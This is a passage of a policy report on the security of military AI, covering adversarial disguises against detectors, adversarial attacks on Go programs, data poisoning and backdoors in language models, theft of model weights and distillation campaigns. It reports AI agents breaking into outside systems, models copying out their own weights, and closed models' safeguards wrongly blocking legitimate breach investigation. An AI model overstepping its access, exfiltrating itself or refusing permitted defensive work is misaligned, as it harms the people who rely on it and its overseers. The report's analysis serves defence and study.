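*SABER* (2025) reports an experiment with a detector for self-driving cars. The researchers replaced a tenth of its training data with images containing worst-case pixel changes and trained it for two more passes through the data. They then inserted into the scene a three-dimensional object they had designed to confuse the original detector, and the retrained detector's performance still declined substantially. This adversarial training was fairly light, and a longer course might have helped more, but the researchers had trained the detector against altered pixels, not objects.

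A military can train a model to recognize targets despite nets, smoke and new paint if it can film or simulate them. Each addition requires more training, and making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on ordinary targets.

### How a benchmark can rank two models wrongly

Suppose model A detects 95 percent of ordinary targets and 50 percent of disguised ones, while model B detects 85 percent of ordinary targets and 80 percent of disguised ones. If a share d of all targets is disguised, A detects 95 - 45d percent of them all and B detects 85 - 5d percent. The two are equal when d is 0.25, so B detects more targets overall when more than a quarter are disguised.

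| Share of targets in disguise | Model A detects | Model B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 85% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 84.5% |
| 25% | 83.75% | 83.75% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% |

A benchmark in which no enemy tries to deceive the model contains only ordinary targets. Model A would score ten points higher on it, but an army that chose A for that reason would have the worse model for a war in which half of all vehicles carry nets.

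The share of disguised targets is fixed in the table, but the enemy chooses it. Against model A, disguising 100 vehicles saves 45 of them from detection. Against model B, it saves only 5. If the enemy uses disguises only when they save at least 20 vehicles in every 100, it will disguise everything against A and nothing against B. Model A will then detect 50 percent of targets and model B 85 percent. B's robustness is valuable even if the army never meets a disguised vehicle, because it deters the enemy from using disguises.

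### Recent results on image detection

Real detectors show a similar trade-off. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a standard detector on about 16,000 photographs of 20 kinds of everyday object, then scored each version from 0 to 100 on how well it found and named the objects. The ordinary version scored 78.7 on clean images and between 0 and 1.7 under six kinds of attack. The adversarially trained version scored 64.1 on clean images and between 15 and 38 under attack.

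If these scores are averaged as in the example above, which is only an approximation for this measure, the adversarially trained detector does better once 28 to 49 percent of the images contain an attack, depending on the kind of attack. The attacks were faint and, if spread evenly over the picture, would change each colour value by only about 1 percent of its range.

The detector was trained against two of the six attacks and did about as well against the other four. All six altered pixels within the same limit, so the protection carried over to new attacks of the same type, which fits the formula. *SABER*, by contrast, tested a different type of attack.

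Lébé and colleagues also tried limiting the model's sensitivity through its design. Their detector has layers whose output cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which keeps a faint disturbance from growing. The design about doubled training time but did not slow the finished model. On street scenes, the clean score fell only from 79.8 to 76.8, while scores under attack rose from 21–35 to 65–76. On images of runways, the clean score barely changed, and scores under attack rose from 2–16 to 20–48.

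These results suggest that robustness may reduce accuracy less when a model has a narrow task, as many military models do. But it is too early to conclude that a narrow model can be made robust with almost no loss of accuracy, because the attacks on street scenes and runways were much weaker than those on the everyday photographs. If spread evenly, they were about a seventeenth as strong per colour value.

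An attack's success also depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. *RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images. It measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image, so guessing would score 0.5. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, five of the seven scored 0.00 and the others 0.03 and 0.05, which means they almost always rated the fake as less suspicious than the real image.

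The researchers then tested whether images made to fool one detector also fooled the other six. Images made against one detector built on CLIP, a widely available image model, fooled other CLIP-based detectors at least 77.6 percent of the time. Images made against two detectors of other designs fooled the remaining detectors at most 34.5 and 18.5 percent of the time. Spotting fake pictures is a different task from finding tanks, but if an army starts from a pretrained model, as most developers do, and the enemy can download the same one, the enemy may be able to prepare an attack without ever seeing the army's own weights.

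### What happened in Go

The board game Go provided the clearest demonstration that a very strong model can have weaknesses that are easy to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than any human. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's response to any position but had no access to KataGo's weights.

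An adversarial program trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97 percent of its games against it at a superhuman setting, with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played Go poorly enough that amateurs could beat it. It won by steering games into a pattern in which KataGo failed to detect that a large ring of its own stones was about to be captured. Human experts learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

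KataGo's developer began training the program on such positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

| Defence | Result against the old adversary | Result against a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | KataGo stopped losing to it | The new adversary won 91% of games, with 6% of KataGo's training compute |
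| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | KataGo won nearly all games | The new adversary won 81% of games, with under 5% of KataGo's training compute |
| A different network design | Not a defence against one particular attack | Attacks of the same ring type still worked |

Tseng and colleagues describe the nine rounds of training as partial protection, and some of the new attacks became weaker when KataGo examined more positions before each move. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. People who had seen the old version could easily handle the new ones, but KataGo had learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general pattern.

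Go should favour the defender, because the rules limit what an opponent can do and KataGo is much further above human level than any vehicle detector. But the adversary could play as many games as needed against an exact copy of KataGo. An enemy in war usually has to drive real vehicles past drones and watch what happens, which is slow and gets vehicles destroyed. The Go results therefore apply most directly to an enemy that has obtained a copy of the model.

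### Poisoned data and altered weights

Data poisoning attacks a model through its training data, before the model is built. The Army Cyber Institute researchers give the example of an enemy that paints red stars on vehicles it expects to be photographed. A model trained on those photographs learns to associate red stars with enemy vehicles. When war starts, the enemy removes the stars from its own vehicles and can paint them on civilian ones to provoke attacks. The researchers compare this to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead German analysts before the Normandy landings.

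The enemy in this example can poison the training data without breaking into a computer, because the images show its own vehicles. Russian crews could do the same to Ukraine's dataset, since they decide what their vehicles look like to Ukrainian drones. This would still be difficult, because the crews would have to mark many vehicles consistently for months, and labellers might notice the marks. The companies that train models on Avengers Labs could not notice them, since they never see the images.

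Language models are more exposed because their developers collect huge amounts of text from the public internet. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make large models hard to poison. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. They varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and trained each combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

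The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text. When the researchers poisoned a finished model during a later round of training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the total.

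Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. But they found that more training on clean text gradually weakened a different planted behaviour.

Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results on whether planted behaviour survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful behaviour in the first stage of training, then trained the models on clean data to carry out computer tasks. In their largest model, with 4 billion weights, the behaviour appeared in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5 percent with another. The 92.7 percent figure is compatible with a success rate of only about 8 percent per attempt. Ordinary tests did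 not reveal the problem, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, found that a later round of clean training switched off a planted behaviour. The two studies planted different behaviours at different stages of training, so comparing them does not show why only one survived. Clean retraining can evidently remove some planted behaviours, but a military cannot count on it to remove one it doesn't know about.

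None of these experiments involved models that recognise vehicles. If 250 planted frames were enough to poison a model trained on Ukraine's 5 million, labellers would have to check 20,000 frames on average to find one. But people review and label those frames, whereas nobody reads most of the text used to train a language model. The results apply more directly to language models that a military uses to sort messages or draft reports, particularly if it builds them on a commercial or open-weight model whose training data it has never seen.

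An attacker who can reach a finished model file can skip the training data and alter the weights directly. The danger is greatest where an army updates its drones' models remotely, because a single altered update could reach every drone. One partial defence takes little computing power. The army computes a short code from the weights it has tested, and each drone does the same calculation on the weights it receives. If even one weight has changed, the codes will almost certainly differ. This check detects changes made after testing, but not poisoning that was already in the model.

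### How China and the United States prepare

The PLA treats an enemy's AI as a target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a training area in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as the Red side's artillery. Many of the targets were decoys or imitations of real units' signatures, and Blue gave away its positions by firing at them. The exercise's controllers ruled more than half of Blue's artillery units destroyed.

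The exercise shows that the PLA practises this kind of deception, but not how much the AI contributed to Blue's defeat. Human gunners have long fallen for dummy guns, so Blue might have lost even without AI. Measuring the AI's contribution would require a second run in which people chose the targets from the same sensor data.

Chinese military writers have developed such tricks into a broader idea, "counter-AI warfare". Defense One, citing the military newspaper PLA Daily, lists its targets as the enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include false signatures and corrupted examples. Attacks on algorithms use inputs or manoeuvres that a model handles badly. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to flooding the battlefield with electronic noise.

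The PLA also prepares for deception by others. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added fake targets to its training, so pilots had to tell them from real ones. PLA Daily has warned that commanders may become too dependent on AI, and has called for simulations that include deception and war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice. Chinese companies sell inflatable copies of radar vehicles with moving parts, and camouflage designed to defeat several kinds of sensor. Newspaper articles and sales brochures are better evidence of intentions than of skill, and Defense One gives no figures for how many PLA units train this way or how well they do.

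The American efforts that Defense One lists are mostly research and testing programmes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on adversarial robustness through a programme called GARD. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, runs TrojAI, which seeks ways to detect planted behaviours in finished models. The Pentagon's office for operational testing has issued guidance on testing AI continuously. Defense One reports no results from these efforts, so its list is not evidence that the models American forces use can withstand deception.

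Defense One also urges the United States to give the units that play the enemy in exercises their own AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment, and to include fake targets in every major exercise. This suggests that neither is routine yet. The article warns of a "deception gap", but it compares Chinese exercises and doctrine with American research programmes, so it does not establish which side's models are more robust.

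How models are tested matters as much as whether they are tested. In 2022 the Army Cyber Institute researchers proposed testing each model against a variety of known attacks before deployment, to produce a numerical measure of its robustness. KataGo's later versions would have done very well on such a test because they had learned to beat the known adversary, but they still lost to a new adversary. A more demanding test would give a separate team access to the model and time to find new disguises, with results for ordinary and disguised targets reported separately.

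### Whether attack or defence is cheaper

Finding one weakness generally takes less effort than removing all of them. In Go, attackers needed only 5 to 14 percent as much computing power as the defender for some of their most successful attacks. In the image experiments, the attacker only had to alter a picture, but defending against this meant retraining the whole model and accepting a lower score on ordinary images. In the poisoning experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison a model, and the defender would have had to search billions of words to find them.

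In each of these cases, though, the attacker had a copy of the model or a way into its training data, and most of the attacks took place inside a computer. On a battlefield, the attacker has to disguise its vehicles one at a time, whereas the defender can retrain the model once and copy it to every drone at almost no cost. For example, an attacker that spends $500 on each of 5,000 vehicles pays $2.5 million. If the defender can collect footage of the new disguise and retrain the model for $200,000, the attacker pays more in each round.

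The defender's cost advantage helps little if retraining takes too long. Until the new model arrives, every drone with the old weights has the same weakness, and the enemy can hold back a new disguise until the day of an offensive so that the defender has no earlier footage of it. Even a week, the time Zvook needs to record a new type of drone, could be longer than the battle.

Kunertova points out that shielding and other physical hardening add cost and weight and reduce endurance, which makes them hard to justify on weapons that armies buy because they are cheap. Adding a second sensor to a small drone raises the same problem.

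Human oversight sometimes helps, because a person can easily see many of the patterns that fool a detector. But Kunertova considers people the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, because they too can be deceived and may lose skills as they hand tasks over to machines. No one can oversee a drone that flies its final approach after jamming has cut its radio link.

Present evidence suggests that attacking a model takes fewer resources than defending it if the enemy can test its methods on a copy of the model or influence its training data. If the enemy can do neither, the balance depends on how many vehicles it has to disguise and how quickly the other side retrains. Nobody appears to have published the costs of disguise and retraining for a real campaign. An army that keeps its weights secret therefore also makes its models harder to deceive, although *RAID*'s results suggest that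 secrecy helps less if the army built them on a model anyone can download.

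## Keeping model weights from theft and capture

An enemy with a copy of a model's weights can run the model itself or test disguises against it until one works. Which use matters more depends on the model. If Russia stole a Ukrainian model that finds Russian tanks, its tank crews would gain a great deal by learning what the model fails to see. Its drone crews would gain little from running the model, because they need to find Ukrainian vehicles (though both armies use some of the same Soviet designs). A large language model that summarises documents, however, would be about as useful to the enemy as to its owner.

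### What a thief gains and still lacks

A model's weights hold the result of all the spending on data, computing and research that went into it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American think tank RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that bill and, according to the report, needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the stolen weights. The report put the price of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so processing a million intercepted messages of that length would cost under $5,000. The architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, is hard to keep secret because many engineers know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

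The price per token applies only if the thief already has suitable hardware. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte of memory, so one running copy needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. An army with thousands of users would need many copies.

Someone who stole a model's weights could soon remove the developer's safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that anyone who can modify an open-weight model can strip out its safety constraints, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights.

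*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. The owner may regain some of that advantage within a year, because the thief has one finished model but not the training data, the training code or the people who know why earlier attempts failed. If the owner completes a better model six months later, the thief falls behind again unless it steals that one too. The thief can narrow the gap by training the stolen model further on its own data, or by distillation. If the model came from a weapon, the thief's engineers also have to connect it to a camera, choose a threshold and make the drone steer by its output.

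### The Ding case

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company involved information about computing infrastructure, which someone who stole only model weights would still lack. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer; the department does not list weights among them. Ding was founding a company in China at the time, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

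A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, ruling that the evidence could not prove Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison minus one day. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but the judge thought it too low for what Ding had done. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him in October.

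The case is good evidence that one employee could take valuable secrets out of Google over about a year, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state directed the theft.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Ding's two thousand pages would come to only about 6 megabytes as plain text. A large model is much harder to move. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

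| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The same model, rounded to half a byte per weight | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A drone's recognition model with 50 million weights | 50 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 6.7 minutes |
| Two thousand pages of text | 6 megabytes | 0.05 seconds | 48 seconds |

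A data centre that limits its outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second gives its guards about three months to notice the theft of a 1-terabyte model. If the owner replaces the model within that time, the thief ends up with an outdated one. The thief could halve the time by rounding the weights more coarsely, usually with some loss of accuracy. The limit does not protect small models or documents.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware to limit how much data can leave the protected area, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the intruder. The developer sets the limit according to the model's size. To leave room for legitimate traffic, the standard suggests moving data-intensive systems inside the protected area and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.

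Limits on outgoing data are awkward for commercial developers because their customers need to receive the model's answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text usually compresses far better than weights, so a developer could set a tighter limit without cutting customers off. A military might not need the compression. A person reads about 25 characters a second, so 1 megabit a second is enough for 5,000 people to read uncompressed text continuously. Drone video sent in for analysis would not count towards the limit because it is incoming data. A headquarters with a few thousand staff could therefore work under a limit that would be far too low for a service with millions of customers.

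An intruder could also hide pieces of the weights in output that looks ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the output for this, so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Neither defence stops an employee from carrying the model out on a memory card, which can hold a terabyte.

### RAND's five security levels

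Most discussions of weight security now use a scale from a RAND study. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six from national security agencies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in, and asked the experts which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop in most cases.

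| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the world's most capable cyber organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same organisations |

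Ding would count as an SL3 attacker. A state that wants to keep a military model from another major power needs SL4 or SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. A military can keep a model on an isolated network, which removes many of the 38 attack routes RAND lists, but some of those routes lead into networks with no outside connection. RAND cites Iran's nuclear programme as one example of a well-guarded target that attackers got into.

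Companies say more about the security they plan than about the level they have reached. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, found that 11 companies' safety policies cover weight security. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has recommended protection between roughly SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter, puts frontier companies at about SL3. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, the speaker estimated that most were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, and said that none of this was publicly stated.

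These are outsiders' estimates, and no frontier company appears to have published an independent finding that it meets a particular level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking genuinely independent audits. Governments appear to have published nothing comparable about their own military models. Even members of Congress have to ask the companies for information. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to five of them in autumn 2026 to ask about their security measures and any known attempts to reach their weights, according to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

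### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

As of December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that no confirmed case was known up to December 2025. Alper makes the slightly weaker claim that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and both developers had already given copies to outsiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. This let the group use the model, which is less serious than having its weights.

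The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole weights in 2025 would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might not know about it.

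### What AI-enabled intrusion changes

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to use, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had broken into its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. Anthropic has also reported that its agents broke into outside systems. Most of the models on Hugging Face are free to download, so the incident is better evidence of what AI agents can break into than of the theft of secret weights.

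Even so, it weakens an assumption behind RAND's levels, that only large, skilled teams can carry out the most difficult operations. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 methods feasible for states but probably not for criminals or lone insiders. AI agents could bring some of the digital methods within reach of smaller groups, though they would help less with planting a device in a building. They could also make the most sophisticated state attacks more common. RAND says even the most advanced states carry these out infrequently, partly because each attack needs a team that tailors its work to one target.

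AI agents working inside a laboratory are a further risk to model weights because they can have much of an employee's access. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists a model copying out its own weights among the dangers that weight security should prevent.

Defenders can use the same skills to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Hugging Face used AI models to investigate its own breach but had to rely on open-weight ones. According to CBS News, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified the investigators' work as an attack and blocked it. A military that depends on a supplier's closed model for its cyber defence should find out beforehand whether the model will do this work.

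It is too early to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more. Either way, limits on outgoing traffic look more useful, because a cleverer intruder cannot push a terabyte through a narrow connection faster. The limits are useless if the intruder can turn them off, so the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires that they be enforced in hardware.

### Models that fall into enemy hands

Military drones and missiles carry AI models into territory where the enemy can recover them. A missile that explodes usually destroys its electronics, but a dud doesn't, and a drone that gets lost because of jamming may land almost intact. Limits on network traffic don't protect model weights stored on a captured memory chip.

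The first protection is to encrypt the weights stored on the drone, so that they are useless without a secret key. But the drone has to decrypt them to run the model, so the key has to be on board. The crew could load it before launch into memory that is erased when the power fails. This costs little, but if the drone lands with its battery still connected, an enemy may recover both the key and the decrypted weights. A brief loss of power in flight would also leave the drone without its model.

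Tamper-resistant chips give better protection. They keep the key inside and erase it if they detect someone opening the casing or interfering with the voltage. If the chip also runs the model, the unscrambled weights never pass along a wire that a technician could tap. RAND recommends a related method for data centres, called confidential computing, which protects weights even while the model is running.

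Cost is the main obstacle to protecting model weights on small drones, as Kunertova argues about protective measures in general. If a secure chip cost $20, it would add 20 to 40 percent to the price of The Fourth Law's $50 to $100 guidance module but would barely change the price of a large missile.

Every drone of a type carries the same weights, so the enemy needs to extract them only once. If the enemy had an independent 1 percent chance of extracting the weights from each drone it recovered, it would have a 95 percent chance of getting them after recovering 300. Giving each drone its own key does not change this, because every key decrypts the same weights. Protection on cheap drones therefore mainly delays the loss of the model.

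An army can use that time by replacing the model on a schedule. Suppose the enemy needs four weeks to extract the weights and find a disguise that defeats the model. If the army replaces the model every six weeks, a disguise based on a drone captured on the first day works for at most two weeks. If it replaces the model every four weeks, the disguise is out of date as soon as it is ready. This only works if the new model has different weaknesses. Retraining on slightly newer footage may leave most of the old weaknesses in place, especially if both versions start from the same pretrained model. The army should test each new model against disguises that beat the old one.

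Commanders can also keep their best model at home and have drones send video to it. That protects the weights, but it fails when jamming cuts the link, so drones that have to fight under jamming must carry models that the enemy can capture.

### The costs of secrecy

RAND urges companies to let fewer people access the weights, but then fewer people can find out directly why a model fails. Security measures can also slow development, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that companies' security teams try to avoid this. For a drone model that needs constant retraining, the delay could do more harm than a theft. If security checks lengthen an update from one week to two, a new enemy disguise works for an extra week against every drone in the force. Strict secrecy makes more sense for a large model that took a year to build and will stay useful for another year.

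Secrecy also limits outside testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and security researchers. A rule meant to keep out spies can shut out all three. Outside researchers found the flaw in KataGo, the Go-playing program, because they had a copy to attack. A military can give cleared testers the same access, but there will be fewer of them, and they may try fewer unusual ideas.

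States face a similar choice when deciding whether to share weights with allies. If five countries hold the same weights and each has a 2 percent chance of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. The Meta and Mistral leaks both involved copies that the developers had shared, which suggests the risk is real. The owner could instead run the model itself and send its allies only the results. But an ally without the weights cannot retrain the model for its own terrain, and it loses access to the model if the connection fails or the two governments fall out.

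## Copying a rival's model through its outputs and open releases

Keeping a model's weights private protects it only partly, because anyone who collects enough of its outputs can train another model on them. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, for legitimate purposes, such as making a smaller, cheaper version of their own model, but a rival can also use it from another country without breaking into a data centre. Copying is even easier when a company has published its model's weights, because anyone can download them.

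Commercial models are the most exposed to copying because they answer questions from millions of strangers. A military's own recognition model doesn't, but an enemy that captured a drone running it could show the camera thousands of pictures, record which objects the drone locks on to, and train a copy on the results. The enemy could do this even if a secure chip hid the weights, but it would be slow, and the copy would also learn the original's mistakes.

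### How one model's outputs train another

In the simplest method, a developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large number of questions and trains its own model (the student) to give similar answers. The teacher's answers serve the same purpose as the labels that people add to Ukraine's drone footage. The developer's choice of questions determines which skills the student learns. The student learns more from answers that include the reasoning behind them, which is why many American developers hide their models' intermediate steps, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security.

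The teacher can also remove duplicates and find errors in data the developer already has. In the earlier example, 5 million frames with 20 percent of labels flipped were about as useful as 1.8 million clean ones. If a teacher corrected three quarters of those mistakes, the same frames would be about as useful as 4.1 million clean ones.

A third method uses the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task many times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training makes the student more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Suppose the student solves a hard programming task in 10 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a 57 percent chance of solving the task at least once in eight tries, but the grader has to identify the correct solution. CNAS points out that checking a simple sum doesn't require a capable model, but checking that a large program still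 works after being rewritten in another language does. Recognising a good solution is often easier than writing one, so a grader may even help the student solve tasks that the teacher would have failed.

All these methods need a reasonably capable student model. In 2023, Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca by training Meta's Llama on answers from one of OpenAI's GPT models. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, puts the cost at $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama. Llama was the student, not the teacher as Elbaum describes it, so the $600 covered only the last stage of training, and Meta had already paid for the rest. A state that wants to copy a frontier model still has to train or download a strong model and find the hardware to run it.

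### The campaigns that American companies reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of fake accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

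The three companies wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek used it as a grader and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot was interested in both of those and in computer vision. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

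CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. For comparison, it cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its R1 model in the stage where a model learns by imitation. CNAS concludes that even when divided among the three companies, the extracted tokens exceed that number by orders of magnitude. But the companies' shares were very unequal. If exchanges were equally long on average for all three, the totals would be:

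| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Compared with R1's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 120 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 times |

CNAS's comparison therefore holds at most for MiniMax, and DeepSeek got less from Claude than it had used for R1. These totals cover only the campaigns that one company, Anthropic, detected, so the real totals could be much higher.

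Copying on this scale is cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $1.5 to $4 million. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites Epoch data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.

OpenAI and Google made similar reports that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told the US House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs and had used third-party services to hide their access. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to extract its Gemini model's reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

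*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba's AI laboratory had carried out the largest such campaign it knew of. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being noticed. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused Moonshot again, along with Zhipu, another Chinese developer.

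Most of this evidence comes from companies that compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic also used its report to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. Fedasiuk favours sanctions, but he too wants a government body that can verify such claims, because so far the accusers have done the forensic work themselves. Three companies described similar conduct, so the campaigns probably happened, but outsiders cannot as easily judge whether each company named the right culprit.

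### Washington's response and Beijing's denial

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. He wrote that such copies don't match the original's full performance but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models*. Under the memorandum, the government is to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, expects these steps to make some difference but not to stop the campaigns, and regrets that the memorandum does not mention chip controls.

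Coordination is a problem because each company sees only part of a campaign. CNAS notes that a customer can reach the same model through its developer or a cloud company, and that cloud companies promise not to show developers what customers ask. American developers have also worried that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

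The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further than the memorandum. The government would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models, and would have to publish a list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to restrict exports to each entity, and the president could block its property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April.

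The Act had apparently not become law by early December. Huizenga (2026) proposed adding the whole Act to a larger House bill in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Lawmakers were still negotiating the annual defence bill at the end of November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the talks included provisions from at least four other chip-export bills. If the Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

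The executive branch could restrict exports to the accused companies without the Act, but as of mid-October it had not done so over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). A bill from later that month would have a standards agency and industry first agree on what a distillation attack is (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

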